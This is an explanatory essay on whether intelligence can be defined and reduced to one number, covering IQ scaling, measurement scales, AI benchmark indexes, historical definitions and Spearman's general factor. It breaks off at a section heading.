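# Whether intelligence can be defined and reduced to one number, in people and in artificial agents

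## What it takes to put intelligence on one scale

In everyday use, intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems in many situations. Psychologists have tried to measure it with modern tests since 1905, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet gave children 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits. He compared each child with others of the same age. Computer scientists now try to measure something similar in machines. Both fields tend to produce a single number, an IQ for a person and an index score for an AI model.

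What a single number for intelligence can mean depends on three questions. Can anyone define intelligence precisely enough to test for it? Within one population of test-takers, such as the adults of one country, does one factor summarise how people differ across many tests? And can agents of different kinds be ranked in one order, from less to more intelligent? (An agent is anything that takes in information and acts, such as a person, an animal or an AI system.) A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

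### Why one answer does not give the next

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) opens with the admission that "nobody really knows what intelligence is" and then proposes an equation for it. But people can agree on an exact definition even when no single factor summarises the population. Suppose everyone defined intelligence as a person's average score on two particular tests, and in one school every pupil who did well on one test did badly on the other. Each pupil would still get a number, but nearly all the numbers would fall in the middle, and a teacher who knew a pupil's average could not guess either score.

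In real human populations, unlike in that school, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and statisticians can summarise the pattern with one general factor. This doesn't settle how to compare a person with a machine or an animal. Some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic problems, which Legg and Hutter describe as trivial for a machine. Among people, skill at arithmetic goes with skill at other things, so an arithmetic score is informative about the rest. That isn't true of a pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at long division but can do nothing beyond arithmetic. Comparing people with animals is also difficult. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through their other senses, so the result would depend heavily on whether the examiner used odours or pictures.

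### Batteries, correlations and IQ

A battery is a set of different tests given to the same test-takers. The correlation between two of the tests is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how their scores are related. At 1, the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, so anyone's score on one test gives their score on the other. At 0, there is no straight-line relation, and below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. A correlation describes a group, so it can't be computed from a single test-taker's scores, and the same two tests can have a different correlation in a different group.

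Tests also use different units, such as seconds, words recalled or problems solved. To put the results on a common scale, statisticians standardise each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average. A pupil who gets 70 on a test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 has a standardised score of 1.

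When many scores rise and fall together, they may reflect an underlying quantity that also varies. Such a quantity is called a latent variable, and researchers infer it from the pattern of scores because nobody observes it directly. Similarly, a visitor who sees a household's car, house and holiday photographs can make a fair guess at its wealth without opening a bank statement. The guess can be useful even if wealth is several things (income, savings, inheritance) that tend to go together. Likewise, a latent variable that summarises test scores well may not have a single cause.

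IQ began as a ratio. As Legg and Hutter recount, a 10-year-old who performed like a normal 12-year-old had an IQ of 120 (12 divided by 10, times 100). Psychologists gave up that method, which never made sense for adults. Modern testers fit the scores of a comparison group to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 115 places someone one standard deviation above the average, ahead of about 84% of the group. With a standard deviation of 25, which Legg and Hutter report as common in Europe, the same performance would give an IQ of 125.

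A score of this kind is norm-referenced, meaning that it gives a position in a population rather than an absolute amount. If everyone in the comparison group solved twice as many problems next year and the testers rescaled the scores, the average IQ would still be 100. This is tolerable for people, whose abilities change slowly over decades. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure because they argue that a relative one fails for machines, some of which may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, with the spread shifting at every advance in technology.

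### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurements by which comparisons and calculations their numbers support. Ranking days from coldest to warmest produces an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the size of the differences between them. A Celsius thermometer provides an interval scale, on which differences can also be compared, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30.

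Ratios of Celsius temperatures still aren't meaningful, because zero on the scale is only the point where water freezes. XYZ Homework's *1.8 Levels of Measurement* explains that it makes no sense to call 80 degrees "twice as hot" as 40, because the claim depends on an arbitrary choice of where to put zero. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 176 and 104 degrees, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.7. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at a true zero, and on it the higher temperature is about 1.13 times the lower.

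Test scores are hard to classify in this scheme. A version of Stevens' table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals, and standard scores as interval with a question mark. The doubt is reasonable, because going from 5 right answers to 10 on a 20-question test may take a week's practice while going from 15 to 20 takes rare talent, or the reverse, depending on which questions the examiner chose. Statisticians have also criticized the scheme itself. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its users ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. The scheme still has a modest use in checking what a claim about scores assumes.

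Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, designed its index as an interval scale. The index combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into one number per model. Epoch chose scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and warns that absolute values mean nothing by themselves. Differences are meant to be comparable, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, every score would be 100 points lower, but the differences between them would stay the same. A score of 160 therefore doesn't mean that a model is twice as capable as one that scores 80.

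### Three agents and three tests

Suppose three agents take the same battery of three tests, each with a top score of 100.

| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, test 1 counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 67.5 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 65 | 65 | 61.25 |
| C | 40 | 25 | 55 | 40 | 40 |

B beats A when the tests have equal weights, but A beats B once test 1 counts for more than 1.375 times as much as each of the others, as it does if the examiner counts it twice. The nine scores give no reason to choose a weight above or below that threshold. Someone hiring for a job that consists mostly of what test 1 measures has a good reason to prefer A, but that reason is specific to the job. Legg and Hutter call the problem of weighting different areas fundamental, and it arises again in their own formula.

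A beats C by 50, 5 and 5 points on the three tests, and B beats C by 10, 55 and 10. With any positive weights, their leads over C add up to a positive total, so C always comes last. One agent dominates another when it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, and neither dominates the other.

Dominance requires only agreement that a higher score on each test is better. It doesn't require a definition of intelligence or a general factor. Ordinal scores are enough for dominance, but not for averages. Suppose the examiner regrades test 1 by squaring each score and dividing by 100. The order on that test stays the same, with 90 becoming 81, 50 becoming 25 and 40 becoming 16. But the equal-weight averages are now 57 for A and about 56.7 for B, so A has taken the lead without changing any answers, while C is still last.

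Standardising the scores removes the arbitrary units but makes the results depend on the comparison group. Among these three agents, B's standardised scores average 0.72 and A's 0.26. Now suppose a fourth agent, D, takes the battery and scores 60, 100 and 0. D's extreme results widen the spread on tests 2 and 3, so B's leads there shrink when measured in standard deviations, while A's lead on test 1 grows a little. The new averages are 0.43 for A and 0.30 for B, so A now ranks above B even though neither agent's original scores have changed.

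The weakness of dominance is that it leaves so many pairs unranked, and more as the battery grows. If C came top on one further test, neither of the two agents that dominate it now would still do so. Such a test is likely to exist when the agents are of very different kinds, as the rat's sense of smell suggests.

### The same pattern among AI models

The leading AI models resemble A and B. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, reported in October that no model led all nine tests in its Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus did better on a coding test (46% against 42%) and on a broad exam of reasoning and knowledge (68% against 64%), while Astra did better on scientific research tasks (63% against 59%) and on hard physics problems (72% against 61%). The index is a weighted average, and Artificial Analysis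 chose to give knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. Because the two models are one point apart, a somewhat heavier weight on physics could reverse their order.

Choosing weights is a problem even for scores that measure something other than intelligence. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) scores models on their effects on people, such as emotional dependence and support for creativity. Giving each benchmark equal weight changed parts of the ranking, and the paper recommends publishing benchmark-level results beside any total. The psychologist David Wechsler similarly wanted human intelligence tests to give a profile of each person's abilities alongside the overall IQ.

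Indexes that use different tests and weights can still produce similar rankings. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) ranks 603 model configurations (a model at a particular effort setting), and its ranks correlate at 0.97 with those of the Intelligence Index. The two lists differ more noticeably near the top, where Muse Spark 1.3 at maximum effort is third in one and sixth in the other. The choice of tests and weights matters most for models with similar scores, which are the ones buyers usually compare.

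Those buyers constantly see models ranked in a single order. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, the firm's home page, offers rankings to help them choose the best model and provider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that launched the model in September 2026, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Epoch's index supported the claim about intelligence. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, though Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) ranks the two models in the opposite order, with Astra at 61 and Fable 5.1 five points higher. Epoch's two-point gap is also small, given that its 90% interval for an earlier model, o3, runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

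Among newer models, the leader still depends on the task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second as of 17 November, but Astra leads on scientific research tasks and on separate tests of 3D design and robotics.

Forecasters rely more heavily on these numbers than buyers do, because a buyer choosing the better of two models needs only their order. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. The comparable figure for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. Claims that progress is steady or speeding up hold only to the extent that the index is an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability.

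Regulators may also come to rely on such scores. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose that the US government measure AI capabilities with "a unified metric such as" Epoch's index, and use the results to adjust how much computing power companies must reserve for serving customers and for safety work. Such a rule would have to translate points into what a model can do, and a high rank is a poor guide to that. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

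## The competing definitions of intelligence

For its 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked 14 American psychologists what they thought intelligence was. The US Army had tested more than a million recruits during the First World War, and publishers were selling more and more tests to schools, but the test writers had never agreed on what the tests measured. Thorndike defined intellect as the ability to respond well, judged by "truth or fact". Lewis Terman called it the ability to think abstractly. Colvin equated it with the capacity to learn, and Rudolf Pintner with adapting to fairly new situations. Thurstone described a mental process in which a person holds back an instinctive response, reworks it by imagined trial and error, and then acts on the improved version.

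Thorndike wasn't troubled by the variety of definitions. He guessed that people sorting human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and so on would agree in about 90% of cases. He regarded definitions as practical tools, and he valued test scores for predicting how well someone would do at other intellectual tasks. A 12-year-old's score predicted book-learning quite well, thinking about machines or crops less well, and dealing with people perhaps least well.

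Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who had proposed the general factor in 1904, complained that intelligence had become a word with "so many meanings that finally it has none" (quoted in Jensen's *The g Factor*, 1998).

### "What the tests test"

Edwin Boring, a Harvard psychologist, suggested a way round the problem in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). He observed that if a large group takes the same test twice, people's scores hardly change, and if the group takes a different test, people differ from one another in roughly the same way. He concluded that the tests measure something stable, and proposed to call it intelligence and find out more about it. He meant "Intelligence is what the tests test" as a narrow starting point, to hold only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He regretted that psychologists hadn't picked a more technical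 word.

The remark is a short statement of operationalism, the doctrine that a scientific concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, call it "empty and circular". It is circular because someone must decide which tests are intelligence tests before those tests can define anything. Ranking people consistently is not enough to make something an intelligence test, since a figure-skating contest also does this fairly well. Boring's partial answer was to look for what very different mental tests have in common.

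Under Boring's definition, an intelligence test can't fail on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Two years earlier, Terman had warned against defining intelligence this way. He argued that no existing scale was adequate for every kind of material at every level of ability, so a new test shouldn't be judged solely by its agreement with the old ones.

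Boring's definition is reasonable as a rule for discussing test results, but it doesn't extend to animals, as Boring himself said, or to machines. A rat's time in a maze reflects some special ability along with whatever general ability the rat has, so the maze can't count as a test of intelligence until someone has shown that maze times correlate with results on other tests.

### Three later attempts at agreement

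In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked about two dozen experts to define intelligence (Jensen counts 25, an EBSCO encyclopedia entry 24). Learning and adaptation were prominent in the answers, as they had been in 1921. Sternberg and Kaufman report one new emphasis, on metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. Sternberg and Detterman concluded that experts still disagreed substantially.

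Eight years later, a group of researchers did endorse one definition. Critics were attacking *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray on intelligence and class in the United States, and the psychologist Linda Gottfredson thought much of the commentary misrepresented the science. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), published in the *Wall Street Journal*, set out 25 conclusions. The first is that intelligence is "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly, among other things, and is more than book learning or skill at taking tests.

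Gottfredson later reported that she invited 131 academics to sign the statement, of whom 100 replied by the deadline and 52 signed. Of the 48 who declined, seven thought the statement did not represent the mainstream and 11 didn't know whether it did. Four of those who explained their refusal rejected its conception of intelligence. The signatures are weaker evidence of an agreed definition than they look, because the academics had about a week to accept or reject all 25 points together and couldn't change the wording.

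The American Psychological Association also responded to the dispute over the book by setting up an 11-member task force, which included three of Gottfredson's signatories. Its report, Neisser's *Intelligence* (1995), which appeared in a journal in 1996, begins by describing how people differ in their ability to grasp complex ideas, adapt to their surroundings, learn from experience, reason and overcome obstacles by thought. This description leaves open whether one thing lies behind the differences. The task force was not alarmed by the lack of a definition, since research seldom begins with one.

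### Seventy-one definitions, or a hundred

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered what they believed to be the largest well-referenced list. Of its 71 entries, 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts (including both statements from the 1990s), 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including one of their own. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, concerns success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent copes with different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning and understanding because an agent would need both to succeed so widely. Their equation is a formal version of this sentence.

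The distilled sentence is closer to how computer scientists think about intelligence than to how an English dictionary defines it. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 definitions from AI researchers, two of the 35 from psychologists and none of the 18 collective ones, although some psychologists do write of ends or purposes in other words. "Learn" or "learning" occurs in 12 of the collective definitions but only two of the AI researchers'.

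About a hundred definitions of intelligence is a fair estimate, but nobody seems to have reached it by counting. The two dozen answers from 1986 and Legg and Hutter's 71 add up to about 95 if none appears twice, and new ones keep appearing. Researchers have collected similar numbers of definitions for a related term, artificial intelligence (AI). *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) analysed 100 definitions of AI in the laws, strategies and agreements of 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording broad enough to include a sundial, and another third had no definition. *Defining Artificial Intelligence!* (Samuel, 2026) is collecting definitions of AI from more than 100 scholars and practitioners. *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018) also surveyed the term.

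In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) object that Gottfredson's definition is mostly a list of examples, which gives no principle for deciding what else belongs. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive [processes]". For artificial systems, they keep the definition but replace these processes with computational algorithms. To make each version measurable, they replace the novel goal with an unfamiliar standardised task whose answers experts agree on.

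### What the definitions disagree about

Many of the 71 definitions differ only in wording. Others would give different verdicts on the same agent.

Some definitions treat intelligence as ability and others as achievement. Gignac and Szodorai's "maximal capacity" is what a person could do when trying hard, which may be far from what the person usually does. They cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between overall intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. Testers can't observe a capacity directly, so they infer it from performance. Colvin explained that vocabulary and arithmetic tests reveal the ability to learn only if everyone has had a similar chance to learn the words and the sums. If two children have equal scores but one has missed two years of school, they are equally intelligent under a definition based on achievement, but probably not under one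 based on ability.

Definitions also differ on whether intelligence is the ability to learn or includes what has been learned. Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", and for the AI researcher Roger Schank it "means getting better over time". V. A. C. Henmon included both the capacity for knowledge and "knowledge possessed". An agent that had mastered everything could no longer improve, so it would stop being intelligent under Schank's definition. A definition based on knowledge alone would apply to an encyclopedia. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which avoids both problems.

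Legg and Hutter's definition mentions success but not the time or computing power used to achieve it. Suppose two agents find the way out of the same set of mazes, one in five minutes on a phone battery and the other after a week in a data centre. They have achieved the same goals in the same environments. Ray Kurzweil would distinguish between them, because he defines intelligence as the ability "to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". The computer scientist Pei Wang makes scarcity central to his definition, which requires an intelligent system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". He reasons that an agent with unlimited time and complete information could just try everything.

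Boring also treated speed as part of intelligence. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so a person who is accurate but slow counts as less intelligent than one who does the same work faster. Sternberg and Kaufman note that people in many cultures care more about how deeply someone thinks than how fast, and that in some cultures they distrust work done very quickly.

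Thurstone's account differs from all of these because it specifies what happens inside the agent. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, two agents that behave identically in every environment are equally intelligent, whatever goes on inside them. Gignac and Szodorai consider that a defect because it leaves no way to distinguish human cognition from computation. But a definition that requires human-like processes excludes machines by wording alone, and Gignac and Szodorai need one definition for people and another for machines.

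### Four hard cases

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second but could only play chess.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine. Its programmers store in a table every sensible conversation lasting, say, an hour. The machine answers each remark by finding a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and typing the next line.

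A search engine holds an index to a large part of the world's written knowledge and retrieves pages that match a query.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell without a brain or nerves. In 2000 the biologist Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a maze that had food at two exits. The mould withdrew from the dead ends until a single tube remained along the shortest route.

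| Intelligence is ... | Deep Blue | Block's machine | Search engine | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doing well in intelligence tests (Boring) | No | Yes, if the test is typed | Only with published answers | No |
| capacity to learn (Colvin) | No | No | A little | A little |
| knowledge possessed (part of Henmon's definition) | Chess only | Yes | Yes | No |
| achieving goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Barely | Yes, in conversation | A little | Barely |
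| adapting with too little knowledge and resources (Wang) | No | No | Arguably | Yes |
| achieving novel goals (Gignac and Szodorai) | Arguably | No | No | Not covered |

Several of these verdicts are open to argument. Deep Blue met novel problems against Kasparov if each position counts as a problem, since most of the positions were new to it. But if the task is chess as a whole, Deep Blue was an expert at the only thing it had been built to do. The slime mould gets "a little" for learning because biologists in Toulouse reported in 2016 that slime moulds learn to ignore bitter but harmless substances such as caffeine. Without that finding, Colvin would have excluded it, since he rejected "adaptability to environment" as too broad because it includes instinct. Gignac and Szodorai's two definitions cover only people and artificial systems, so they don't apply to a slime mould.

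Block's machine, which converses by looking up its replies in a table, is the most damaging case for definitions based on outward behaviour. It would converse as well as a person and would seem to learn, because the table includes conversations in which it remembers your name. Block concluded that it has no intelligence and only replays that of its programmers. Defenders of behavioural definitions can reply that no such machine could exist. If a questioner had just 1,000 sensible things to type at each of 100 turns, the table would have to cover 10^300 possible sequences, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. That doesn't refute Block, whose argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, but it does show that behavioural definitions lack a limit on resources. Any real machine with the same conversation must produce its answers from vastly less storage,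 and the lookup table doesn't meet definitions that include such a limit, as Wang's and Kurzweil's do.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess stood for thinking itself until Deep Blue won, and then suddenly mattered less. The title suggests that people change the standard once a machine meets it, which is partly fair. But it was reasonable to drop chess as a test of general ability, because Deep Blue, like the pocket calculator, was excellent at one thing and couldn't do anything else.

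Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had displayed achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was far less evidence of intelligence. Such judgements date quickly, and this one applied to the models of the time. Later models could meet the same criterion, success at goals that are new to the system, most clearly by solving a problem nobody had solved before.

### Clever agents with foolish goals

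An agent might learn languages, raise money and outwit its opponents, all to count the blades of grass in every park in the world. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, this agent is highly intelligent because the definition doesn't restrict the goals. Sternberg's "successful intelligence" also includes it, since he asks only for skill in attaining whatever you want in life within your social setting. The psychologist George Stoddard would have excluded it because his definition requires activities with several marks of quality, including "social value".

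Stoddard's condition would make a wartime codebreaker less intelligent when public opinion turned against the war, although nothing about the codebreaker had changed, and would leave no way to describe a clever fraudster. Cyril Burt, the British educational psychologist, called intelligence a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral". Colvin likewise wanted a separate test of character, having seen many students at Brown University whose college results didn't match their test scores. People do call a pointless goal stupid. Such a goal is sometimes evidence of poor reasoning, for instance when pursuing it defeats everything else the agent wants, but the grass counter has no such conflict.

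### Whether so many definitions have one subject

Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley and a leading defender of the general factor, proposed that psychologists drop the word "intelligence", as chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things. He reasoned that if there were one thing to define, experts should have moved closer to agreement between the symposia of 1921 and 1986, and they hadn't. Sternberg, a critic of the general factor, had also given up on a single definition by 2024. Progress Focused's *Why a universal definition of intelligence is impossible* (2024) summarises an article in which he compares the search for one to the quest for the Holy Grail. He had already argued in *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) that intelligence is an interaction between person, task and situation rather than a trait inside a person.

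People can define a word differently and still be talking about the same thing, contrary to the argument's assumption. Most people couldn't define "game" in a way that covers chess, patience and football, but they agree about most examples. Philosophers call this a cluster concept, meaning one with many typical features, none of which is required. Thorndike's guess of 90% agreement and the overlap Legg and Hutter found suggest that intelligence is a similar concept. In a reference entry, Serpico attributes the variety in current research to different explanatory aims and practical needs, which would produce different definitions even of a single thing.

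Treating intelligence as a cluster concept explains how people can use the word without defining it, but helps little with measurement because it doesn't specify how much each feature counts. This makes it hard to compare Deep Blue with the slime mould, since they have almost no features in common.

Another reply is that measurement can come before definition. Natural philosophers built thermometers in the 17th century without knowing what heat was. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly, and experimenters investigated why. In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, finally proposed an absolute scale based on the theory of heat engines. Boring's provisional definition fits this history well. If intelligence tests are like early thermometers, a good definition of intelligence may come at the end of the research.

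The journalist Walter Lippmann noticed a weak point in the analogy before Boring wrote. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, pointed out that people have learned to isolate length and weight in anything, whether soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules. Temperature can be isolated in this way too, since a thermometer can be put into soup or seawater. Agreement between intelligence tests supports treating them as early thermometers for people, but not for anything else.

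Jensen was less sceptical than his comparison with phlogiston suggests. He regarded precise definitions as essential to science, and as conventions that researchers adopt to get on with their work. He wanted to start from observable test performance, define an ability as something a person can do repeatedly and to an objective standard, and then study how abilities correlate. His advice about the word "intelligence" applied only to comparisons within one species. *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016) includes a reply from James Flynn, the New Zealand researcher known for showing that IQ scores rose over the 20th century. Flynn thought Jensen was wrong to reject the concept. He thought intelligence needs defining on two levels, one of which must be exact enough to check whether scores predict school results. The exact level alone can't decide between rival theories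 that each come with their own test.

Intelligence can be defined exactly by convention, but experts have failed to find a convention that also captures everything people ordinarily mean by the word.

### Values and the history of eugenics

Jensen dropped the word "intelligence" partly because it had become loaded with value judgements and prejudice. The philosopher Stephen Cave went further in 2020, arguing that the concept itself developed partly to justify ranking people by sex, class and race, and that this history still influences debates about AI. Sourdi's *(Re)defining Intelligence* describes intelligence as both a socially constructed category and an object of science.

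The early texts contain much that critics can cite. Terman's contribution to the 1921 symposium uses "moron" as an ordinary technical term. Boring discussed the Jukes and the Kallikaks, two families whose histories eugenicists used to argue that "feeble-minded" people should not have children. Eugenics was a movement that sought to improve the population by controlling who reproduced. Boring thought the evidence inconclusive because upbringing could explain it, but he wrote that "degenerate strains naturally grow up in an environment of degeneracy". Testing also had opponents at the time. In *The Future For The Tests*, Lippmann (1922) asked how testers could claim to measure inherited endowment when their observations began at the age of four. History Matters describes a wider public worry that assigning men their place by test conflicted with American democracy.

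One reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is sound. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the modern idea of correlation, and researchers still use it. Another reply, the last point in Gottfredson's statement, is that research findings can't determine a society's goals and can only help estimate what different policies would achieve. A researcher interviewed in the University of Illinois' *The social side of intelligence* (2023) accepts that the history is bad and argues that people can deliberately use the tests to serve equity.

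These replies address the misuse of results better than the choice of what to test. What a society admires doesn't change the formula for a correlation, but it does affect which tasks are thought to require intelligence. Terman thought it was a mistake to condemn a test because its scores barely predicted success as a mill hand or a streetcar driver, so he had already decided which kinds of success mattered. Sternberg and Kaufman collect examples of people who decided differently. In Zimbabwe, the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially with other people. Chewa adults in Zambia include cooperation and obedience. In one Kenyan village, where many children have parasitic infections, adults see an advantage in knowing which herbs to take, but no Western test would include this knowledge.

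Sternberg and Kaufman also report a study of ethnic groups in San Jose, California. The more closely a group's parents shared the teachers' idea of intelligence, the better its children did at school, and the groups ranked in the same order on both measures. Sternberg and Kaufman infer that teachers rewarded children raised with the teachers' own view of intelligence. With so few groups, differences in income or language could produce the same pattern, so the inference is weaker than the perfect match suggests.

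Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li applied the point to AI in 2023. They argued that designers of AI benchmarks make the same kind of value-laden choices as designers of IQ tests, and that no benchmark can be neutral. They said designers should therefore record the values behind their choices. Measurement can still be exact, since two people who disagree about whether chess or herbal medicine belongs in a test can agree on how well someone did at each.

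## The general factor and how it is calculated

The first evidence for a general factor came from a few dozen English schoolchildren. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman compared how well pupils did at school with how finely they could distinguish musical notes, shades and weights. At a village school, he used three rankings of the children's intelligence. The teacher ranked them for cleverness, and the oldest child and then the next oldest ranked the others for common sense, according to *On Charles Spearman's 1904 work* (Testa and Brandes, 2024). All nine correlations between the three rankings and the three sensory measures were positive, averaging 0.38.

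Spearman's best-known figures come from 22 boys at a preparatory school, all of whom took music lessons. He had their examination results in four subjects, their scores on a pitch test and a ranking of their musical ability.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
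| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and they have found it in almost every battery of mental tests since. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports a recent example in which 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests and all 55 correlations were positive.

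Spearman noticed that the correlations also fall steadily down each column and along each row, except that mathematics correlates slightly better with music than with pitch. He concluded that a single common function lay behind all six measures, and that classics depended on it most and music least. He thought the pattern was far too regular to be due to chance. But a modern calculation for a correlation of 0.57 among 22 pupils gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, so some of the regularity was probably due to chance.

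### The one-factor model

An equation makes the idea exact. Let z be a person's standardised score on a test, and g the person's level on the general factor, also standardised. Then

z = λg + e

where λ is the test's loading, the strength of its relation to g, and e is a part specific to that test. The specific part includes any special skill the test needs as well as luck on the day. The model assumes that e is unrelated to g and to the specific part of every other test.

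The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product across all the test-takers. Multiplying (λ₁g + e₁) by (λ₂g + e₂) gives four terms: λ₁λ₂g², λ₁ge₂, λ₂ge₁ and e₁e₂. The last three average zero because the specific parts, e₁ and e₂, are uncorrelated with g and with each other, and g² averages 1 because g is standardised. So the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, λ₁λ₂.

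Four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would therefore have these correlations:

| | Test 1 (0.8) | Test 2 (0.7) | Test 3 (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 (0.7) | 0.56 | | |
| Test 3 (0.6) | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Test 4 (0.5) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs in each split gives 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42. All three products equal 0.168, because each is the product of all four loadings. Spearman later made this equality his standard check, because a positive manifold alone doesn't guarantee it. For the four school subjects in his table, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close for so small a sample.

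The check fails when two tests share something that the others lack. If tests 3 and 4 were both vocabulary tests and correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.30, the product that includes their correlation would double to 0.336 and the other two would stay at 0.168. Spearman found in 1904 that two Latin exercises had more in common with each other than the general function could explain, and so did two French ones. He treated this as an exception that arises only among closely similar tasks.

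The correlations are also enough to calculate the loadings. The product of test 1's correlations with tests 2 and 3, divided by the correlation between tests 2 and 3, is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of test 1's loading, 0.8. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that g accounts for, so g accounts for 64% of the variance on test 1 and 25% on test 4. The average over the four tests is 43.5%. Some studies instead report g's share of the variance the tests have in common, rather than of their total variance. That share is 100% here, because these tests have nothing in common except g.

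A person's g can only be estimated. The best estimate weights the tests in the ratio 2.2 : 1.4 : 0.9 : 0.7, and it correlates with g at 0.89. Such an estimate is easy to confuse with g itself. dynomight (2021) points out in *Factors of mental and physical abilities* that once a person's g is known, one test score gives no further information about the others. A reader replied that this isn't true of an average score, because if two people have the same average on two tests, the one who did better on the first must have done worse on the second.

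### Correcting for error

Measurement errors lower correlations, and Spearman devised a correction that psychologists still use. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. He tested it on a case where the true correlation should have been 1. A man and a woman each shot several times at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the man's series correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The corrected correlation was 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1.

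When he corrected the village-school figures in the same way, he got a correlation of 1.01 between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination, and concluded that the two were the same. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the result mostly shows how rough the inputs were. Dividing by low reliabilities, which are uncertain, can turn a modest correlation into a very high one.

### The first principal component

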